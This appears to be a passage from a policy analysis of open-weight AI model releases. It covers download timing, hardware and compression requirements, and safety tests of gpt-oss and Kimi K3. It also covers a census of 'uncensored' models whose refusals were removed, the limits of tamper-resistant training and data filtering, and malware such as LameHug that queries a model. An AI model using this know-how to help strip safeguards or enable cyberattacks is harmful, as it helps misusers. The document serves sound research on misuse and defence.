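That chance is already 51% after one week, when F is 1.4%, and 96% after two weeks, when F is 6%. The typical download comes around day 71, so an intervention on day 14 would come before most downloads but almost certainly too late to stop the first capable misuser. The assumption of random timing is also optimistic, because a capable misuser who watches for new releases can download the weights within hours.

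## gpt-oss and Kimi K3, 2025–2026: from download to working use

A capable misuser can download a model within hours of its release, but needs a machine that can run it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, comes in two sizes, one for a good home computer and one for a single data-centre processor. Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is more than 20 times as large as the bigger gpt-oss model. Commey distinguishes obtaining a model's weights from using them effectively, and cites Kimi K3 as a case where effective use may come later. Most home computers could not run Kimi K3, but people with a large server could run compressed copies within days.

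### Comparing models at the same age

Total downloads favour old models over new ones and small models over large ones. To correct for both, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM (nothing to do with computer memory):

RAM = D(t) / C(t)

D(t) is the number of downloads a model has t days after its release. C(t) is the cutoff, the tenth-highest download count at the same age among popular models of similar size. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model in its size class had at that age. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. They chose tenth place over the average because one very popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

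The table compares gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, with MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same size class (100 to 250 billion weights). The last column is the cutoff, which is downloads divided by the score.

| Days since release | gpt-oss-120b downloads | RAM | MiniMax M2.1 downloads | RAM | Implied cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 429,000 | 19.19 | 93,000 | 4.16 | 22,000 |
| 14 | 788,000 | 10.18 | 195,000 | 2.52 | 77,000 |
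| 30 | 2.7 million | 13.09 | 246,000 | 1.19 | 206,000 |
| 60 | 6.5 million | 13.68 | 323,000 | 0.68 | 475,000 |
| 90 | 10.3 million | 21.68 | 372,000 | 0.78 | 475,000 |
| 180 | 21.5 million | 20.31 | – | – | 1.06 million |

MiniMax M2.1 started with downloads at four times the cutoff but fell below it by day 60 because its downloads grew more slowly than those of its rivals. Similarly, the score for gpt-oss-120b dropped by almost half in the second week because the cutoff more than tripled while the model's downloads less than doubled.

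Some of the change in these scores comes from how they are calculated. The cutoff stayed the same between days 60 and 90, so both models' scores rose in exact proportion to their downloads. Fewer models have a long enough history to count at later ages, which can make the raw cutoff fall. When it does, Lambert and Brand keep using the earlier, higher value. The late rise in gpt-oss-120b's score from 14 to 22 may therefore exaggerate its gain on its rivals.

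RAM measures a model's popularity relative to its class, not its total reach. At 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads and a score of 20.31. DeepSeek OCR, the small text-reading model, had 21.4 million downloads but a score of only 2.30, because downloads are much higher in the small-model class. A hub that reviewed only models with high scores would miss small models that are downloaded just as often.

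A hub that relies on early scores can also misjudge which models will last. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64 after a week, well below MiniMax M2.1, but 9.55 after 90 days.

### Early downloads as a share of the total

Lambert and Brand also give 180-day totals for two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, so these models' early shares can be compared with those worked out above for DeepSeek OCR.

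| Days since release | DeepSeek OCR (3 billion weights) | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 14 | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| 30 | 20% | 13% | 28% |
| 60 | 44% | 30% | 52% |
| 90 | 60% | 48% | 79% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kimi K2 Thinking spread earliest in relative terms, possibly because fewer automated systems keep downloading such a large model and inflating its later total. With only three models to compare, this is only a guess.

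The shares also depend on where the count ends. By 23 May 2026, 291 days after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads. Its share at day 30 falls from 13% to 7% when measured against that total. In their text, Lambert and Brand date the first gpt-oss release to September 2025, a month late. If they counted days from then, the true early shares are even lower.

Based on these figures, removing a model seems to remain useful for limiting casual users' access for weeks after release. Suppose a hub had removed gpt-oss-120b and 90% of later users had found another copy or a substitute (m = 0.9). Removal on day 7 would have averted 0.98 × 0.1, or 9.8%, of access over the half-year. Removal on day 30 would have averted 8.7%, about one percentage point less. The hub could avert much more access by blocking re-uploads than by removing the model about three weeks sooner.

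But 2% of 21.5 million is still 429,000 downloads in the first week. Even if only one in a thousand left a lasting copy with a separate owner, more than 400 people could have re-uploaded the model or passed it on. It would already have been too late to keep the model from a misuser, who needs only one copy.

### Memory

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if its memory can hold the weights. The space they need is roughly:

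gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

OpenAI published gpt-oss with most weights at about 4 bits each. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has about 22 billion weights, which take up 11 gigabytes, and it runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger one takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Even a hobbyist can start using these models soon after downloading them.

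Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at 4 bits each the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot kept some parts at 16 bits, so the weights took up 1.56 terabytes when they appeared on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks called experts and uses only some of them at a time. For each token (a word or part of one), it uses 16 of its 896 experts. That amounts to about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the model's total. This saves much computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

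Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI. That figure is meant for a company serving many customers efficiently at once. vLLM's setup guide, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 accelerators, which is enough for one misuser with one task.

### Compression

Storing each weight less precisely reduces the minimum further. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, published compressed copies of Kimi K3 on 29 July, two days after the original weights, according to Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports how closely each copy matches the full model.

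| Version | File size (GB) | Memory needed (GB) | Same most likely next token as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,560 | 1,600 | 100% |
| Larger "2-bit" | 861 | 880 | 90% |
| Smaller "2-bit" | 711 | 726 | 84% |
| Larger "1-bit" | 649 | 665 | 81% |
| Smaller "1-bit" | 594 | 610 | 79% |

Despite the name "1-bit", the smallest file uses about 1.7 bits per weight on average, because good compression keeps the most sensitive parts more precise. The compressed copy often chooses a different next word from the original. That word may be just as good, so a score of 79% doesn't mean that 21% of the answers are wrong, but over a long task the differences may add up.

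The quality of a compressed copy also depends on who made it. On Unsloth's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, the full Kimi K3 scored 1.46, Unsloth's smallest copy scored 2.58, and a slightly larger copy from another group scored 54.56. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, but a gap that wide suggests that users who download the first compressed file they find may get a badly damaged model.

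In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the smallest copy ran on four Nvidia B200 accelerators at 36 tokens a second. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, qtum published two compressed versions and ran them on one server with eight H100s (an older Nvidia accelerator) and two terabytes of ordinary memory. Within a short time, the hardware had come down from the recommended 64 accelerators to a single machine, though few people own such a machine.

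Earlier Kimi models needed less hardware. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes compressing that trillion-weight model from 1.09 terabytes to 245 gigabytes. A computer with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory could then run it at about five tokens a second. InfoQ (2025) reported that in November 2025 the programmer Awni Hannun ran the uncompressed Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple M3 Ultra desktop computers at 15 tokens a second.

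Such a machine is too slow for some uses. At five tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes over three minutes, which a patient person can tolerate. A million tokens, which an AI agent can easily use on a long task, would take more than two days. Slow hardware is therefore a weak barrier to getting a few answers, but a stronger one to running an agent on long tasks.

### Smaller models with similar ability

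Distillation avoids the memory problem by training a small model to imitate a large one. DeepSeek released smaller models alongside R1, including a distilled version with about 32 billion weights, a twentieth as many as R1. In Lambert and Brand's count of May 2026, it had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1. Removing only R1 would have left people with a model that was much easier to run and trained to reason in the same way.

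Distilled models also shrank quickly. The 32-billion-weight version scored 41 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's composite index in January 2025. That May, an 8-billion-weight version distilled from DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 42, so the memory needed for that level of general ability had fallen by three-quarters in four months.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how soon the best closed models' abilities reach consumer hardware. In August 2025, it found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. A Qwen model with about 30 billion weights, which fits on the gaming card once compressed, scored 53 at the end of July 2025, less than eight months later. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 49 a week later.

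Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. In a ranking based on people's votes, for instance, the same Qwen model was still below o1, although it was above a leading Anthropic model from October 2024. Small models can also store fewer specialist facts, so someone who needs obscure knowledge to misuse a model may wait longer than the general scores suggest.

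A later comparison, Hugging Face's community article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), tracked the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's index score rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The scores also can't be on the same scale as Epoch AI's figures, in which gpt-oss-20b already had 49 in 2025. The comparison still shows that a laptop no more powerful than before could run far better models.

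Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on local AI, that one 32-gigabyte gaming card would match GLM-5.2, an open model slightly weaker than Kimi K3, in roughly 18 months. Osman's company works on local AI, so he may be optimistic. Even if he is right, a casual user who wants to run such a model privately on one gaming card would wait longer than any staged release described so far lasted.

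### Renting and hosting

Most people who want to run a large model can rent a computer by the hour, as an early LLaMA user did with a single processor in 2023, instead of waiting for cheaper hardware. Suppose an accelerator rents for $3 an hour. A server with eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. That would deter a curious teenager but hardly an organised criminal group. In the terms Zhang uses to describe attackers, large models exclude those who lack money or infrastructure, and renting means that attackers with enough money don't need their own infrastructure.

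Hosting firms also remove the setup work. They run the model on their own machines and charge by the token. At launch, Moonshot AI charged $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

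Rented machines and hosted models restore some of the control that a developer gives up by releasing weights. A hosting firm can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, and a rental company can at least refuse a customer. These measures work as long as the misuser has no better option, such as running an equally useful model on their own computer, where no company can refuse them. Falling hardware requirements therefore shorten the period in which hosts can limit misuse, even if the hub itself does nothing.

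### Checking downloads against use

Download counts miss most hosted use, so figures from hosting services are a useful check. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most-used open models each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of those models' tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a matching rise in downloads. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 supplied up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025.

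Unlike download counts, OpenRouter's figures mostly cover people who chose not to run the model themselves, and a few heavy users can account for many tokens. Lambert and Brand find that usage and download data broadly show the same countries' models gaining. For a single large model, though, usage and downloads can differ widely, so a low download count is poor evidence that few people can use it.

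Scans for exposed servers could test the figures by counting machines that run the models. Programs that serve models often listen for requests at a standard network port, and some owners leave them open to the internet by mistake. A scan can count those machines and often list the models on them, including copies whose download no hub recorded. The count is a minimum because it misses servers behind firewalls and models on private laptops. It is least informative about capable misusers, who have good reason to hide their servers.

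### OpenAI's worst-case tests before gpt-oss

Hardware would not protect anyone from misuse of gpt-oss, so OpenAI had to judge the danger before release. Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests before they publish it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests are of little use for an open-weight model, because an attacker can alter it. They therefore altered gpt-oss-120b themselves to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and kept the altered versions private. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

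OpenAI tested whether such a model would reach the level its safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, and the altered model scored slightly higher than o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

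The cyber results changed little. The altered model stayed below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that extra security training did not fix, such as poor use of time and stopping too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, an open model that was already available scored at or near its level. The altered version was somewhat better overall than the other open models.

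Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the rivals' true limits may be higher and gpt-oss may add less than it appears to. But they also note that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Anyone who kept the weights can also try methods developed after OpenAI's staff ran their test in 2025.

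Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further risk in comparing each release with existing open models. Each new model can pass the comparison by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet a long series of them can bring open models to the High level. The researchers therefore advise developers to judge absolute danger as well.

### What Kimi K3 could do on arrival

Less than a year later, Kimi K3 was well ahead of earlier open models at cyberattacks. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which covers two main tests.

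| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to the point of full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got further on both tests than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, but remained far behind the best closed models. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

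Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar strengths in a copy of the model that the security company hosted itself. Kimi K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

The network test also gives a rough sense of how much the hardware barrier matters for this kind of misuse. The institutes allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. Generating that many at the 36 tokens a second that Unsloth measured would take 32 days. Much of the total is text the model reads, which goes faster, but a small private server would still be slow. Through Moonshot's hosted service, even 100 million tokens of output would cost only $1,500.

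Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July, 11 days before it released the weights, and the institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone willing to misuse the model through Moonshot's service could therefore have had the capability from that date, although Moonshot could still have monitored for abuse and closed the account. Holding back the weights delayed only private, unmonitored use. Moonshot had four days to reconsider after the assessment appeared, but it released the weights on schedule.

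## A census of 8,608 altered models, 2025: how safeguards disappear after release

Kimi K3's safeguards were weak from the start. Many other open-weight models refuse most harmful requests when they are released, but other people soon publish altered versions that do not. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the first large survey of these altered versions. It found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, with 43 million total downloads. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models.

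### How the census was made

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for 18 terms that suggest missing safeguards, such as "uncensored". He removed duplicates and models that don't generate text, such as image generators. The census ends on 9 September 2025.

A keyword search misses altered models with uninformative names, like the ones volunteers used to hide deepfake adapters. It can also pick up models that never lost their safeguards, because one of the search terms was "roleplay". Compressed GGUF files appear in 53.5% of the repositories. Many of these are probably conversions of altered models that appear elsewhere in the census, so the number of distinct alterations is likely well below 8,608.

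Altered models made up about 0.4% of the two million models on the hub. Together, they had only slightly more downloads than a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories.

### Growth

The number of new altered models per month rose from 2023 onwards, fastest in the second half of 2024. It jumped after major releases such as Llama 2 and the first Mistral models, which suggests that some people were ready to alter each new model as it came out. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj attributes to a shortage of notable new models to alter.

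It may have been temporary. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 that had been altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. That implies a doubling every five to nine months, depending on when in 2024 the first count was made. Hugging Face as a whole grew by only about half between September 2025 and November 2026.

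People mostly alter models already popular with users. Llama models account for about half of the census, but Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, while Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but falling interest in Phi would explain the drop equally well.

### Testing 20 of the models

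Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by taking a leading candidate from each family, preferring large, recent ones that could run on a single powerful processor. He gave each model 50 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had drafted and he had revised. The prompts included requests for a phishing script, racist arguments and false news, and nearly all were worded plainly, with no attempt to trick the model.

GPT-5 then sorted the responses into six categories, from refusal to full compliance. To check the sorting, Sokhansanj classified 300 responses himself, and GPT-5's classifications matched his on 99.3% of them. In the compliance rate, partial compliance counts as compliance, and errors and nonsense count as refusals.

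| | Unmodified models (5) | Altered models (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Standard deviation | 12.0 points | 11.4 points |
| Errors or nonsense | 0% | 3.2% |

One unmodified model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, complied with 39% of the requests. Without it, the average for unmodified models would be about 14%. Compliance rose most on requests for harmful instructions such as phishing scripts, from almost nothing to more than 75%, and least on requests for biased content.

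Size made no consistent difference to rank. An altered model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and a compressed model ranked second. However, the 20 models tested all had 14 to 70 billion weights, while the most common size in the census is about 8 billion.

Several of the altered models come from families with no unmodified model in the test, so the gap of 61 percentage points is also not a strict before-and-after comparison. "Unsafe" has a broad meaning here. Sokhansanj wrote many of the prompts to match Chinese or European law, and one asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing such a poem breaks a Chinese rule but does not help anyone commit a crime in most countries.

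### Answering and helping

Sokhansanj argues that altered models keep their abilities, citing their low rate of errors and nonsense. But he did not test whether the instructions they gave would have worked, and a fluent answer that complies with a request can still be wrong or useless.

Other tests suggest that altered models often lose little ability. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* compared a popular altered Qwen model, downloaded about 216,000 times, with the original. The altered model scored 83.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original. It scored about six and seven points lower on two measures of whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

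The damage to a model's general ability can be much worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in many ways and measured both their willingness to help with harmful requests and their general ability. The version of one Qwen model that complied most with harmful requests scored 18% on a difficult knowledge test, down from 59% before it was altered. Measured by compliance alone, it would have seemed the most dangerous version, although it had lost most of what made the original useful.

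A rough measure of useful help multiplies the two quantities:

useful answers = share of requests answered × share of answers that are correct

Suppose an altered model answers 80% of requests but only 20% of its answers are correct, so it gives useful help 16% of the time. A stronger model that answers only 19% of requests, with 90% of its answers correct, gives useful help 17% of the time. The weaker model complies about four times as often but is no more useful to a misuser.

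Removing refusals also adds no knowledge, so a small model's abilities are still limited after it is altered. OpenAI measured capability more directly in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, which compared an altered model's biology skills with those of experts. But even an altered chatbot with no expertise can encourage isolated people who are considering violence, which worries Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher quoted by WYSU, more than the accuracy of its answers.

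### How soon the first altered version appears

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on Friday 14 August 2026. Two days later, another team had removed the model's refusals, according to Engenious' company blog post *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026). The developer of one removal program has said that he altered a Gemma model within 90 minutes of its release. He has an interest in making the work look easy, and he may not have made the altered model available to others that quickly.

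These two examples range from an hour and a half to two days. Engenious says the usual time to publication is less than a week, but gives no data to support this.

The census has no such times for individual models in 2025, but it shows how fast altered versions accumulated. Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April 2025, and by 9 September Sokhansanj had found 429 altered Qwen3 repositories, or about three a day. At that pace, the first probably appeared within days. Very large models may take longer because fewer people have the hardware to alter and test them. Even so, altered copies of a large DeepSeek model were trending alongside the original in autumn 2026.

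A hub that wants to keep casual users from altered versions of a model therefore has at most a few days before one appears and has to be removed. Taking down the original after that does not remove the altered versions, and the developer cannot fix the problem by releasing a replacement, because people can alter it just as quickly.

### Whether removing a few accounts would help

A small number of accounts supply most of the downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the top five accounts supply 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 nearly 86%. In the abstract, the first share is given for the top 5% of providers instead of the top five, which is almost certainly an error. The top 5% of the 1,303 accounts in the census would be 65 accounts, which must have at least as many downloads as the top 20.

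This concentration seems to offer the hub an easy way to intervene. Suppose it removed the largest accounts, and that future downloads would otherwise have followed the same pattern. The immediate reduction would equal those accounts' share. Other people would then re-upload the files, or users would switch to similar ones. If this restores half of the missing downloads every h months, the average reduction over the first year is:

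average reduction = share removed × h × (1 − 2^(−12/h)) / (12 × ln 2)

| Accounts removed | Immediate reduction | First-year average if half returns every month | First-year average if half returns every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 | 21.5% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Largest 5 | 60.6% | 7.3% | 32.8% |
| Largest 10 | 76.8% | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Largest 20 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 46.4% |

How quickly files are re-uploaded matters more than how many accounts are removed. Removing five accounts and keeping copies of their files off the hub for months would prevent about three times as many downloads as removing 20 accounts whose files quickly return.

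Nobody has measured this speed for altered language models. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, a copy was back on the same hub in little more than a week, so the column for monthly return may overstate how long a removal lasts. People can also replace a missing model without finding a copy, because software can now make the alteration automatically in minutes. Some suppliers do not depend on hub accounts, such as the company that launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" in October 2026 (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

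Recovery may be slower if Sokhansanj is right that users prefer accounts with an established reputation because good altered models take skill to produce. A newcomer would need time to earn the same trust, and casual users might meanwhile download broken files or give up. But much of the leading accounts' work seems to be converting and hosting other people's models, which is easier to copy than altering a model well.

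Two of the download figures are hard to reconcile. All clearly labeled GGUF repositories together had 2.76 million downloads, but the largest account alone had 9.2 million, and all seven of its models in the test were GGUF files. Either most of that account's downloads came from other formats or one of the figures is wrong. This casts doubt on Sokhansanj's conclusion that users mostly prefer uncompressed models, and some doubt on the exact shares in the table.

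Removing whole accounts would have drawbacks too. At least one of the leading accounts also hosts popular compressed copies of ordinary models, and altered models have legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The hub could remove only the altered models and give approved researchers access to them, but it would then have to check each applicant.

### Training that resists alteration

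Developers could instead make safeguards harder to remove. One approach, tamper-resistant training, prepares a model to keep refusing after someone has tried to alter it. Its inventors often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, each step being one small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers test it, the best methods last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the related technique of unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it. Others have reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples.

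Hossain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, trying nine kinds of attack on each of 21 models, five of which had extra protection. They rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on the knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no harder to alter than those with 8 billion.

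The most resistant of the protected models scored 0.12 lower than the unprotected original under the worst attack. But the protection had also cut that model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, and few people would choose to use it. Some defences worked against a deliberately weak attack, and one reduced a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore protect against accidental damage, such as a company weakening the safeguards while adapting a model for its own work, even though it doesn't stop a determined person.

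A model protected against one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to others. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods to raise the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Filtering the training data

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has been a much more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data stripped of biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter discarded 8–9% of the documents. A more selective version, which checked suspicious documents with a second program, used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in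 the filtered models.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous information. The models still performed poorly after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Removing such a model's refusals would let it answer questions about this biology, but the answers would still be poor.

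O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 an hour per processor. Someone who can run it for that long can run it for longer. They expect collecting training material to be the main obstacle. The documents they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Casper and colleagues are less sure that this would be a serious obstacle.

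Only one person has to meet that cost before everyone else can download the result. Suppose someone spent $50,000 on the data and published the altered model. Repositories in the census with known download counts averaged about 5,500 downloads, which would bring the cost to about $9 per download, and the same data could be used on the next filtered model. But the people who publish altered models today are mostly individuals and small teams who can do it almost for free. Few of them would spend $50,000, and a criminal group that did would have little reason to share the result. Filtering could therefore keep casual users from a dangerous capability for much longer than refusals do, even if it only delayed a well-funded group.

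Filtering training data has a clear weakness, because a model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but no combination withstood both further training and a prompt containing the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than novices, and that nobody has properly tested whether the same is true of models.

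The effect of filtering training data also varies with the subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics or for simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. An attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data had little effect. Many of the requests in Sokhansanj's test, such as phishing scripts and false news, need only ordinary writing skills, which no developer would filter out. Filtering is similarly difficult for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

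## Qwen2.5-Coder and LameHug, 2024–2025: from release to recorded misuse

An altered model causes harm only when someone acts on its answers, and there are far fewer public records of that than there are altered models. One of the best-documented cases involved an unaltered model, Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model for writing software that Alibaba released in November 2024. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug that got its commands from the model.

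### The attack

The Qwen (2024) repository on Hugging Face has files dated 11 November 2024. The next day, Willison reported that the version with 32 billion weights wrote good code and ran on his Mac. The Qwen team rated its coding ability equal to that of GPT-4o, a closed model OpenAI had offered since May.

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA learned of emails sent to government bodies, supposedly by a ministry official, with an attachment containing LameHug (*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, 2025). When opened, LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands that would gather information about the computer and copy its documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Another version was disguised as an AI image generator.

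CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, describes the group as controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) supports the attribution, reporting that Google had already identified APT28 using the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in June. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks also lists APT28 as the user, but the entry relies on other organisations' reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

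The first known use therefore came in June 2025, between 201 and 230 days after the model's release. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* dates the Ukrainian alert to 17 July, at least 17 days after that first use.

### Cutting off a hosted model

Whenever LameHug needed commands, it sent a request to a model on Hugging Face, which runs models for users as well as storing their files, instead of using a copy of its own. Such requests normally carry a token, a kind of password tied to an account. Hugging Face could cut off commands to copies of LameHug by revoking the token they used, closing the account or no longer running the model. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes this as a general weakness of malware that relies on built-in keys.

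Every request to a hosted model goes through the provider, so the provider can block a user at any time, but it can't block someone who runs their own copy of the weights. How long a block keeps an attacker out depends partly on how he got access. Google thinks APT28 probably used stolen tokens, but Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* treats the question as unsettled and notes that Hugging Face's free service required no credit card. Revoking a stolen token keeps the attacker out until he steals another, but he may need only minutes to replace a closed free account. Some malware is also built to survive such blocks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program whose operators can send it new keys for Google's closed Gemini models.

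Because the weights were public, APT28 could also have run the model on a modest server of its own. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Hugging Face could disable copies of LameHug already on victims' computers, but it could not keep the model from the group. Deleting the weights from the hub in July 2025 would not have helped either, because they had been public for eight months.

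### Other recorded cases

The table measures each lag from the model's release to its first known use, or to the first report if the date of first use is unclear.

| Model and release date | Recorded use | Lag (months) | Actor | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, July 2023 | 25 | Criminal seller | Weak: the seller's own account of the base model |
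| LLaMA, February 2023 | ChatBIT, a military assistant, June 2024 | 16 | Researchers linked to China's military | Strong for a prototype, none for use in the field |
| Mixtral, December 2023 | A later WormGPT, October 2024 | 10 | Criminal seller | Moderate: the chatbot revealed its hidden instructions |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, November 2024 | LameHug, June 2025 | 7 | APT28 | Strong for use, moderate for attribution |
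| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | PromptLock, August 2025 | Under 1 | University researchers | Academic prototype, not an attack |
| Eight open models | Attack on Taiwan's government, August 2026 | – | Suspected Chinese group | Moderate: one security company |
| Qwen and DeepSeek, with the closed model Claude | Attacks on Asian governments, by September 2026 | – | Chinese-speaking operator | Moderate: one security company |
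| Altered models run locally | BOSSAI attacks, by November 2026 | – | Lone operator in Taiwan | Strong: detailed evidence from the operator's own systems |

The last three rows have no lag because each operator used several models, so no single release date applies.

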